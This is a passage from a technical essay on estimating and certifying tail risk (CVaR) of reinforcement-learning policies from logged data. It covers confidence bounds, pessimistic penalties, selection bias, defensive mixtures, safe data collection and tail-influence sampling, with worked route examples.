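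| Exact calculation for two outcomes | 1,154 | 23,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein, weighted disasters | 3,320 | 66,000 |
| Brown's bound | 30,500 | 610,000 |
| Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound | 223,000 | 4.5 million |

Brown's figure is only for comparison, since the long route's returns are not continuous. The bounds differ enough that a failed test may be due more to the choice of bound than to the policy.

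### Why bootstrap intervals are narrower

Chandak and colleagues also offer a bootstrap interval. The analyst resamples the original record many times, with replacement, and estimates the CVaR of each new record. The spread of these estimates, after a correction for bias and skew, gives the interval. In their tests, these intervals were much narrower than the guaranteed bounds, but they warn that the intervals may not contain the true CVaR with the stated probability.

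The bootstrap interval is narrower because it uses only the variation in the record and doesn't reserve any probability for the worst possible return. If the record contains no long-route disaster, neither does any resampled record, so every estimate is 8 and both ends of the interval are 8. This happens in 37% of two-route records, so a nominal 95% interval misses the true CVaR at least 37% of the time. Bootstrap intervals are reasonable when the record contains many tail episodes, but they can't account for disasters missing from the record.

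### Pessimism built into the return distribution

Some methods make the learned return distribution itself pessimistic, so that the agent avoids poorly known actions while it learns. CODAC, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2021, lowers every quantile of an action's return distribution by the same amount. If Q(τ) is the return at quantile level τ, it becomes

$$\tilde Q_{s,a}(\tau)=Q_{s,a}(\tau)-c(s,a)$$

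where c(s, a) is a penalty for that state and action. The mean and the CVaR both fall by c. A penalty large enough for the uncertainty in the tail is far too large for the middle of the distribution, and one that suits the middle is too small for the tail.

In *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Iwaki and Osogami replace c(s, a) with a penalty φ(s, a, τ) that can differ between quantiles. They analyse one step of the backward calculation for an action that appears N times in the data. At a quantile where the return has density f, they show that the error is governed by

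$$\Delta=\frac{1}{f}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2|S||A|}{\delta}}$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The penalty should be at least this large, so it grows where visits are few and where returns are thinly spread.

Suppose traffic makes the long route's returns vary around 8 with a standard deviation of 1, and there are no disasters. The table shows Δ for 500 trips, two routes and 95% confidence. The last column gives the large-sample standard error, from another theorem in the same paper.

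| Quantile | Density f | Δ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.027 | 2.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.1% | 0.0034 | 20 | 0.42 |

The error grows toward the tail, but Δ grows much faster and greatly overstates the increase. The theorem's simplest version, which bounds the error by 2Δ, also requires a minimum number of visits, which in this example is about 20 for the median and about a million for the 1% quantile.

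An analyst doesn't know the density, so Iwaki and Osogami trained ten models of the return distribution and set the penalty to half the standard deviation of their predictions at each quantile. They tested this on a simulated inventory problem, using a mix of data from a trained expert and a random policy. Over ten training runs, their method learned more stably than CODAC and ended with a better mean and CVaR over the worst 10%.

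This result supports varying the penalty, but it comes from one task, and the test measured the quality of the learned policies, not the accuracy of their estimated tails. The ten models also learn from the same data. If the data contain no disasters, all ten may predict ordinary returns in the tail, and their close agreement would make the penalty small where it is most needed. The theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes a positive density everywhere and the long route has no returns between −100 and 8.

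Penalties can also accumulate over an episode. Iwaki and Osogami prove that the final estimate can fall by the penalty at the first step plus γ/(1 − γ) times the largest penalty at any step, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.1 at every step lowers the estimate by 10 points.

### Choosing and judging with the same data

A policy trained on the explorer's data tends to avoid actions that ended badly in that data. The actions it still takes will look safer than they are, since their good results were partly luck.

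Suppose the explorer spreads 10,000 episodes evenly over 20 routes, and each of 20 candidate policies always takes a different one. Every route has a 0.7% chance of disaster and a CVaR of −67.6 over the worst 1%. Any given route has a 3% chance of 500 trips without a disaster, but the chance that at least one of the 20 routes has such a record is 45%. An analyst who picks that route and applies the single-route calculation concludes that its chance of disaster is below 0.6%, when it is actually 0.7%.

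One solution is to judge the chosen policy on data not used to train or choose it. Another is to use bounds that hold for all candidates at once, which for 20 candidates means giving each bound a failure probability of δ/20. With 500 clean trips, doing so raises the limit on the chance of disaster from 0.6% to 1.2%. Splitting the record into 250 trips for choosing and 250 for judging gives exactly the same limit. The joint bound is tighter than the split with fewer than 20 candidates and looser with more. Both methods give a CVaR bound of −100 for 20 candidates.

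The number of trips per route that joint bounds require grows slowly as candidates are added. Establishing a CVaR above −20 takes 2,308 disaster-free trips per route with 20 candidates, and 3,815 with 1,000. But a route with the original 0.2% chance of disaster has only a 1% chance of completing 2,308 trips without one.

Bourigault and Bourigault prove a similar result for policies that must keep costs within a budget in all but a share u of cases. In the family of problems they study, the required number of records is of order

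$$\frac{W\,u\,\ln(K/\delta)}{\gamma^2}$$

where W is the largest weight, K is the number of candidates and γ is now the margin by which the safe policy meets the limit. Their simulations confirmed that reusing the data without a correction fails and that splitting it reduces the chance of approving a good policy.

A company can also waste data by keeping only the weighted records of successes, because it then no longer knows which action caused each failure. The factor u in the formula becomes 1 − u, so for u = 1% the requirement rises about a hundredfold. The company can still recover the bound if it also stores each candidate's total weight and total squared weight, along with the same totals for the successes.

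A training method usually searches a continuous range of policies, so the analyst can't count the candidates. For single decisions, *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* instead uses the Natarajan dimension, which measures how flexible the range is. The paper's main bound on the error in F is wider when it covers all policies at once than when it covers one fixed policy. For the two-route data, it is about 1.9 times as wide if the dimension is 1 and about 4.9 times as wide if the dimension is 10. Matching the fixed-policy width would take roughly 4 times as much data in the first case and 24 times as much in the second.

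The same paper recommends choosing the policy with the highest lower bound on CVaR. If R(π) bounds the error in F for policy π, the chosen policy's CVaR is at most 2(D/α)R(π\*) below that of π\*, the policy with the highest CVaR. This guarantee requires good data only on π\*, but a risk-seeking explorer may provide the least data on that policy.

The paper concludes that optimising a risk measure is statistically no harder than optimising the mean, which is true of how fast the error shrinks with more data. But the constant in the error bound is still D/α for CVaR and D for the mean, so by these bounds the worst 1% requires 10,000 times as many episodes as the mean for the same accuracy.

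### What a passed test means

A policy that passes a valid 95% test can have less than a 95% chance of being safe. Suppose half of all candidate policies have a 0.2% chance of disaster per trip and half have a 0.3% chance, which is too high to count as safe. A test that requires 1,154 trips without a disaster passes 9.9% of the first group and 3.1% of the second, so 24% of the approved policies are unsafe. If nine in ten candidates were unsafe, 74% of the approved ones would be.

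Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, make the same distinction for a test of training data. Their method selects episodes that appear safe and checks 200 episodes sampled from the whole dataset. It then certifies, with an error probability of at most 10%, that no more than a quarter of the selected episodes exceed a cost budget. They note that when certificates are rare, more than 10% of those issued can be wrong.

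The certificate applies to the selected episodes, not to the policy trained to imitate them. The method issued certificates on only four of fifteen tasks, but the trained policies kept their average cost within the budget on twelve. A missing certificate is therefore weak evidence that a policy is unsafe.

### Aversion to chance and caution about ignorance

Risk aversion differs from caution about limited data, just as risk-seeking differs from optimism. CVaR reflects aversion to randomness in the returns, while a lower confidence bound reflects uncertainty that shrinks as data accumulate. An operator can want either one without the other, and their effects compound when both are used.

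| | True chance of disaster, 0.2% | Highest plausible chance after 500 clean trips, 0.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | −13.6 | −56.5 |

A cautious allowance for uncertainty lowers the estimated mean by only 0.4 but the estimated CVaR by 43, because CVaR multiplies the effect of any added chance of disaster by 1/α. An operator who sets a strict α and a strict confidence level separately can therefore end up with a much stricter test than intended.

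A Bayesian analyst can account for uncertainty about the chance of disaster only once, by averaging over its possible values before calculating the CVaR. If the analyst starts by treating all values as equally plausible, the predicted chance of disaster after 500 clean trips is 1/502, and the CVaR is −13.5. This is close to the true value only by coincidence. Another common starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives −2.8, so the verdict depends on an assumption that the data provide little evidence for or against.

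The original two-route record of 10,000 episodes isn't enough to approve any policy if the requirement is a CVaR above −20 at 95% confidence. The data show that the short route is dangerous, and 500 trips on the long route are too few to show that it meets the requirement, even if all of them are clean. A test that only accepts or rejects would reject both routes without distinguishing these reasons, so a third verdict, "inconclusive", is useful. For the long route, zero to three disasters in 500 trips would be inconclusive, and four or more would show with 95% confidence that it doesn't meet the requirement. More data could change the verdict on the long route but would only confirm that the short route is dangerous.

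## Collecting data from which the tail can be judged

More episodes from the same explorer would eventually show whether the long route is safe, but the explorer takes that route in only one episode in twenty. An operator who can still decide how to collect the next 10,000 episodes can do better, most simply by running the careful policy in some of them.

### Giving the careful policy a share of the episodes

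Suppose the careful policy runs a share ε of the episodes from start to finish and the explorer runs the rest. If an episode has probability P_π under the careful policy and P_β under the explorer, its probability under this arrangement is εP_π + (1 − ε)P_β. Dividing P_π by this mixture instead of by P_β gives the weight

$$w_{\text{mix}}=\frac{P_\pi}{\varepsilon P_\pi+(1-\varepsilon)P_\beta}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)/w}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

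where w is the ordinary weight. The bound holds because (1 − ε)/w can't be negative. With ε = 0.1, no weight exceeds 10, however long the episodes are and however much the policies differ. Statisticians call this a defensive mixture. *Policy Gradient with Active Importance Sampling* (2024) notes that the weights are bounded in this way for any set of data-collecting policies that includes the one under evaluation.

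The bound requires one policy to control the whole episode. If the agent instead chose between the policies at every step, following the careful one with probability ε, each step's ratio could reach 1/ε and the weight of an H-step episode could reach (1/ε)^H. The table shows how different the results are, even though both arrangements give the careful policy 10% of the decisions. It uses the ten-step task in which the explorer matches the careful policy's action half the time.

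| Who chooses the actions | Largest weight in any ten-step task | Weight of a matching episode here | Matching episodes in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer only | No limit | 1,024 | 10 |
| Careful policy at 10% of steps | 10 billion | 395 | 25 |
| Careful policy in 10% of episodes | 10 | 9.9 | 1,009 |

The analyst has to weight every episode against the mixture, whichever policy ran it. Weighting each episode against its own policy would give the 1,000 careful episodes a weight of 1 each and the roughly nine matching explorer episodes a weight of 1,024 each, so the nine together would count about nine times as much as the thousand.

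If the explorer changed while it learned, the mixture weights each version by the share of episodes it ran. *Trajectory-Based Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the computation then grows with the square of the number of episodes, because the analyst needs the probability of every episode under every version. With 10,000 episodes from 10,000 versions, the analyst needs 100 million probabilities. Updating the explorer once every 100 episodes would reduce this to a million.

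The careful episodes must come from the final version of the careful policy, since the bound doesn't cover a policy that changed afterwards. Which policy runs an episode must also not depend on the conditions in that episode. If the careful policy ran only on clear days, the weather's probabilities would no longer cancel.

In the two-route example, a 10% share nearly triples the number of long-route trips.

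| Share of episodes run by the careful policy | Long-route trips | Chance that none ends in disaster | Standard deviation of estimated CVaR, worst 1% | All disasters while collecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 37% | 21.6 | 476 |
| 10% | 1,450 | 5.5% | 12.7 | 430 |
| 50% | 5,250 | Below 0.01% | 6.7 | 248 |
| 100% | 10,000 | Practically zero | 4.8 | 20 |

The mixture also restores support. In the earlier ferry example, the 1,000 careful episodes would include about five ferry trips, each with a weight of 10.

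However, bounded weights don't make rare failures appear in the data. In the earlier example with the bridge and the mountain pass, the explorer almost never took the pass, and 99% of its records contained no disaster there. With a 10% careful share, 90% of records still contain none, and their estimates remain about half the true value. Estimates improve in the other 10%, where one disaster on the pass now makes them about five times too high instead of 50 times.

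### Searching for a more informative policy

The careful policy is not always the best one to run. The ideal failure sampler described earlier would produce its failures far more often than it does itself. Hanna, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search*, proposed searching for a policy close to that ideal. Their method starts with the policy under evaluation, runs a batch of episodes and adjusts the data-collecting policy β in the direction

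$$\mathbb{E}_\beta\Big[(wR)^2\sum_{h}\nabla\log\beta(a_h\mid s_h)\Big]$$

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to β's parameters. This makes the actions in an episode more likely in proportion to the square of its weighted return. As those actions become more common, their weights fall, which keeps the search from concentrating on them indefinitely. Each batch gives an unbiased estimate, so the episodes used in the search also count towards the evaluation.

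In a small grid world, 100 episodes from the resulting policy gave an estimate of a half-trained policy's mean return with 85% less squared error than 100 episodes from the half-trained policy itself. For a fully trained policy, whose returns varied much less, the reduction was 31%. In another test, one action gave a large reward, and the search helped most when the evaluated policy rarely took that action.

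These results are for the mean. The same formula would work for CVaR if the shortfall below the cutoff, (ν − R)⁺, replaced the return, but the search would then learn only from episodes in the tail. At the bridge, the careful policy has one disaster in 10,000 episodes, so a search starting from it would usually run for thousands of episodes before it had anything to learn from. An explorer that already crosses often would be a better starting point.

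Hanna and colleagues also note that a search hardly helps when the variation in returns comes from the environment, as it does on the long route.

### What precision costs in disasters

A bolder explorer needs fewer episodes to estimate the chance of disaster at the bridge, but it still has to record as many disasters. The relative error of the estimate is roughly one over the square root of the number of recorded disasters, so an error of 10% takes about 100 disasters whichever policy collects the data. The careful policy would need a million episodes to record that many, while an explorer that crosses half the time would need 2,000.

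In the two-route example, collecting data with the risk-seeking explorer reduces neither the number of episodes needed nor the number of disasters. The careful policy would have 100 long-route disasters in 50,000 episodes. To collect as many, the explorer would need a million episodes and would have about 47,600 disasters in total, nearly all on the short route.

*Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2024) directly limits the harm from data collection. It looks for the data-collecting policy with the least variance whose expected cost exceeds that of the evaluated policy by at most a chosen percentage. The method works backward from the last step and imposes the limit in every state, using estimates of future reward and cost learned from older logs without a model of the environment's transitions. The evaluated policy always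 satisfies the limit, so a solution exists, and the best one has no more variance than the evaluated policy's own episodes.

They set the permitted excess to zero in their experiments. In a grid world with 1,000 states, their method's episodes incurred 14% less cost than the evaluated policy's, while those of an earlier method that only minimised variance incurred 60% more. To match the accuracy that the evaluated policy's episodes gave at 1,000 units of cost, the earlier method needed 880 units and theirs needed 425. On five simulated robots, theirs needed between 425 and 746 units, and the earlier method needed more than 1,000 on three of them.

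Such savings are possible when informative actions are not especially costly. If the cost is the disaster itself, as at the bridge, allowing no more cost than the careful policy incurs means crossing no more often than that policy does, and the gain in precision disappears. Chen and colleagues also estimate only the mean return and limit only the average cost.

*SaVeR* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024) instead limits the total harm during collection. It assumes a default policy with a known safety score, and requires the total safety score over all episodes so far to stay above a fixed fraction of what the default would have achieved. The algorithm keeps a cautious estimate of the margin above this minimum. While the margin is positive, it first spends some episodes learning which actions are safe, then runs a policy chosen to reduce the evaluation error. When no margin is left, it returns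 to the default policy. In simulations, this reduced the error faster than the alternatives and stayed within the limit.

Mukherjee and colleagues prove that in some environments no strategy can both stay within the limit and collect data efficiently, even when the variability of each reward is known. Their theory covers the mean return and assumes known transition probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee a precise tail estimate.

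Running the careful policy also leaves fewer episodes for exploration, which can slow learning. McCarthy and colleagues' optimistic explorer found a safe path that a cautious learner often missed. Careful episodes are most useful for evaluation once the policy has stopped changing, so it seems sensible to explore boldly first and increase the careful share towards the end. This schedule doesn't help at the bridge, where the most precise data are also the most dangerous to collect.

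### Spending queries where they affect the tail

In a simulator, an analyst can often place the agent in a chosen state, take an action and observe what happens next. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, work out how to divide a fixed number of such queries among state-action pairs. They use the observed outcomes to fit a model of the return distribution by the backward recursion, then calculate the CVaR from the model.

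Their method scores each pair by how much a single observation there can change the estimated CVaR. Let q be the VaR, let z_{h−1} be the reward accumulated before step h, and let U_{h+1}(s′, v) be the expected shortfall of later rewards below v, starting from state s′. The influence of observing reward r and next state s′ after taking action a in state s is

$$\phi_{s,a}(r,s')=-\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\mathbf{1}\{s_h=s,a_h=a\}\big(U_{h+1}(s',q-z_{h-1}-r)-\bar U\big)\Big]$$

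where Ū is the average of U over all the outcomes that could have followed. The sum runs over all steps because the agent may visit the same state several times in an episode. If σ_g is the standard deviation of this influence for pair g, and the pair receives n_g queries, the variance of the estimated CVaR is approximately

$$\sum_g \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g}$$

With a fixed total, this is smallest when each n_g is proportional to σ_g, a rule that Jerzy Neyman published for surveys in 1934.

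The careful policy crosses the bridge in 0.1% of episodes, and 10% of crossings return 108 points less than the cutoff, so the bridge has σ = 0.001 × 108 × 0.3/0.01 = 3.24. The road always returns 8, so its σ is zero, and all the queries should go to the bridge even though the careful policy rarely crosses it. With 10,000 queries, the estimated CVaR has a standard deviation of 0.032, compared with 0.05 from 10,000 of the explorer's episodes and 1.08 from 10,000 of the careful policy's.

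The analyst doesn't know σ in advance, so Tail-Influence Sampling begins with a pilot that queries every pair equally often. It then fits a provisional model, estimates each σ and divides most of the remaining queries in proportion to these estimates, spreading a small share evenly over all pairs. The final estimate uses only the queries made after the pilot. Bourigault and colleagues prove that as the budget grows, the error approaches that of an analyst who knew every σ, even when the pilot's queries count toward the budget.

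A small pilot can easily miss a rare disaster. With 41 pilot queries, a pair with a 0.2% chance of disaster shows none 92% of the time. Its estimated σ is then too small, and it receives few further queries. As a safeguard, the "anchored" version applies the defensive mixture to queries, averaging the influence-based shares with shares based on how often the policy visits each pair. Every pair then keeps at least half of what either rule would have given it, so the variance is at most twice that of the better rule. This safeguard doesn't help if the pilot also missed the way into the dangerous state, because both shares are then too small.

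For the CVaR over the worst 10% of runs, the table shows the mean squared error of the estimate from queries divided by that of the estimate from complete runs of the policy with the same sampling budget. A ratio below 1 means the queries gave the smaller error.

| How the queries were divided | CliffWalking | Inventory | MMLU-Pro, six language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 27 | 0.45 | 7.9 to 18 |
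| By visits | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| By influence on the mean | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.8 to 21 |
| By influence on CVaR | 0.24 | 0.30 | 1.4 to 26 |
| Anchored | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.65 to 1.02 |

CliffWalking resembles the earlier Cliffwalk grid, but only a third of moves go in the intended direction. With 400 queries for each of 149 pairs, Tail-Influence Sampling had 41% less error than dividing queries by visits, 18% less than dividing them by influence on the mean, and 76% less than using complete runs. With 50 queries per pair, it did slightly worse than dividing them by influence on the mean. The inventory task simulates a shop whose stock is occasionally disrupted.

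In the language-model test, a model answers a multiple-choice question from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and then reviews its answer five times. The state is the latest answer and the model's confidence in it, so the analyst can reconstruct any of 91 prompts and query it directly. The plain method failed badly because pilots missed rare outcomes, and for two of the six models it was worse than dividing the queries equally. The anchored version was the most accurate for five models and almost tied with complete runs for the sixth.

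A second test used numerical questions about financial reports, with one selection and two reviews per run. At the two largest budgets, the anchored version had 12% to 32% less error than complete runs for Phi-4-mini. For Qwen3-4B, whose answers hardly varied, it had 1.6 to 2.1 times as much error as complete runs.

All these gains require querying chosen states, which a live explorer can't do. A car has to reach the icy stretch before anyone can observe what happens there, and the trip may be slow and dangerous. The method is therefore useful for simulators and for workflows whose prompts an analyst can rebuild, but not for choosing which states a robot visits in the real world.

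### When CVaR moves in step with the mean

Even with such access, the tail sometimes needs no special treatment. Suppose the highest possible return is x\*, and returns below it have a total probability of less than α. The worst α of episodes then includes every return below x\*, and the remaining 1 − α all return exactly x\*. The mean is therefore α × CVaR + (1 − α)x\*, which rearranges to

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R]-(1-\alpha)\,x^*}{\alpha}$$

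On the long route, x\* is 8, the mean is 7.784 and disasters have a probability of 0.2%, well below α = 1%. The formula gives (7.784 − 0.99 × 8)/0.01 = −13.6, which is the correct CVaR. On the short route, disasters have a probability of 5%, which is more than α, and the formula gives −540 instead of the correct −100. If α is raised to 10%, the formula gives the correct CVaR for the short route, −45.

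When the formula applies, every observation's influence on CVaR is 1/α times its influence on the mean, so the same division of queries is best for both. The mean-based division is also easier to learn, because it doesn't depend on an estimated cutoff.

The best division of queries for estimating the tail can differ greatly from the best one for estimating the mean when ordinary returns vary too. Bourigault and colleagues give an example with ten equally likely actions. One returns 0 with probability 10% and 5/9 otherwise, while the other nine return 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability. All ten have the same mean and variance, so a mean-based rule divides the queries equally. But the cutoff for the worst 10% of returns is 1/3, and only the first action can return less than that. Putting nearly all the queries on that action reduces the squared error tenfold.

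With 400 queries per action, including the pilot, Tail-Influence Sampling had 16% of the error of an equal division in this example. When the researchers gave all ten actions the same mix of returns, so that an equal division was best, it had 4.3 times as much. The method beats a fixed division only if

$$1+D<(1-\rho)A$$

where ρ is the pilot's share of the budget, A is how many times more variance the fixed division has than the ideal one, and D measures how far the learned shares fall short of the ideal. In an intermediate version of the example, A was 1.3 and the pilot used 25% of the budget. The right side is then 0.97, so even perfect shares could not have repaid the pilot.

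The pilot can also show whether the queries need to be divided differently for the tail than for the mean. Bourigault and colleagues compare the shares based on CVaR with those based on the mean. If at least 21% of the queries would go to different pairs, they use the anchored method. Otherwise, they average the mean-based and visit-based shares. This rule chose the better or an equally good method in 141 of 148 cases. Four of the seven mistakes came from Qwen3-4B on the financial questions, where failures were too rare for a small pilot to measure.

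Collecting data specifically for the tail therefore helps when a few states account for most of the uncertainty about it, ordinary returns vary enough to misdirect a mean-based rule, and the pilot is large enough to include the bad outcomes. For a rare disaster like the one on the long route, collecting the data that give the most precise estimate of the mean works just as well.

### A short trial of the careful policy

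If neither a simulator nor a long mixed run is available, the operator can run the careful policy briefly before deployment. The operator can use these episodes without weights, logged probabilities or a model, and they remain valid even if the explorer acted on information missing from its record. However, a short trial will probably contain no rare failures.

| Careful policy's chance of failure | At least one failure in 100 episodes | In 1,000 episodes | Episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one |
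|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Nearly 100% | 59 |
| 1% | 63% | Nearly 100% | 299 |
| 0.2% (long route) | 18% | 86% | 1,497 |
| 0.01% (bridge) | 1% | 10% | 29,956 |

A trial of 100 episodes is therefore a good check for large errors, such as a policy that fails 5% of the time because the analyst's model was wrong. It can also reveal unfamiliar behaviour before it causes harm. If the careful policy takes a ferry that isn't in the data in 0.5% of episodes, a trial of 100 episodes has a 39% chance of including at least one ferry trip, and a trial of 1,000 has a 99% chance, even if no ferry sinks.

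A trial can also add to the evidence from the explorer. The earlier zero-failure test required 1,154 clean long-route trips to establish a CVaR above −20. If the explorer's record contains 500 clean trips and the operator fixed the total in advance, 654 clean trial episodes would complete the test. The explorer would need about 13,000 more episodes to make that many long-route trips, and about 620 of those episodes would end in disaster, compared with an average of 1.3 in the trial. Even so, the trial would have only a 27% chance of finishing without a disaster.
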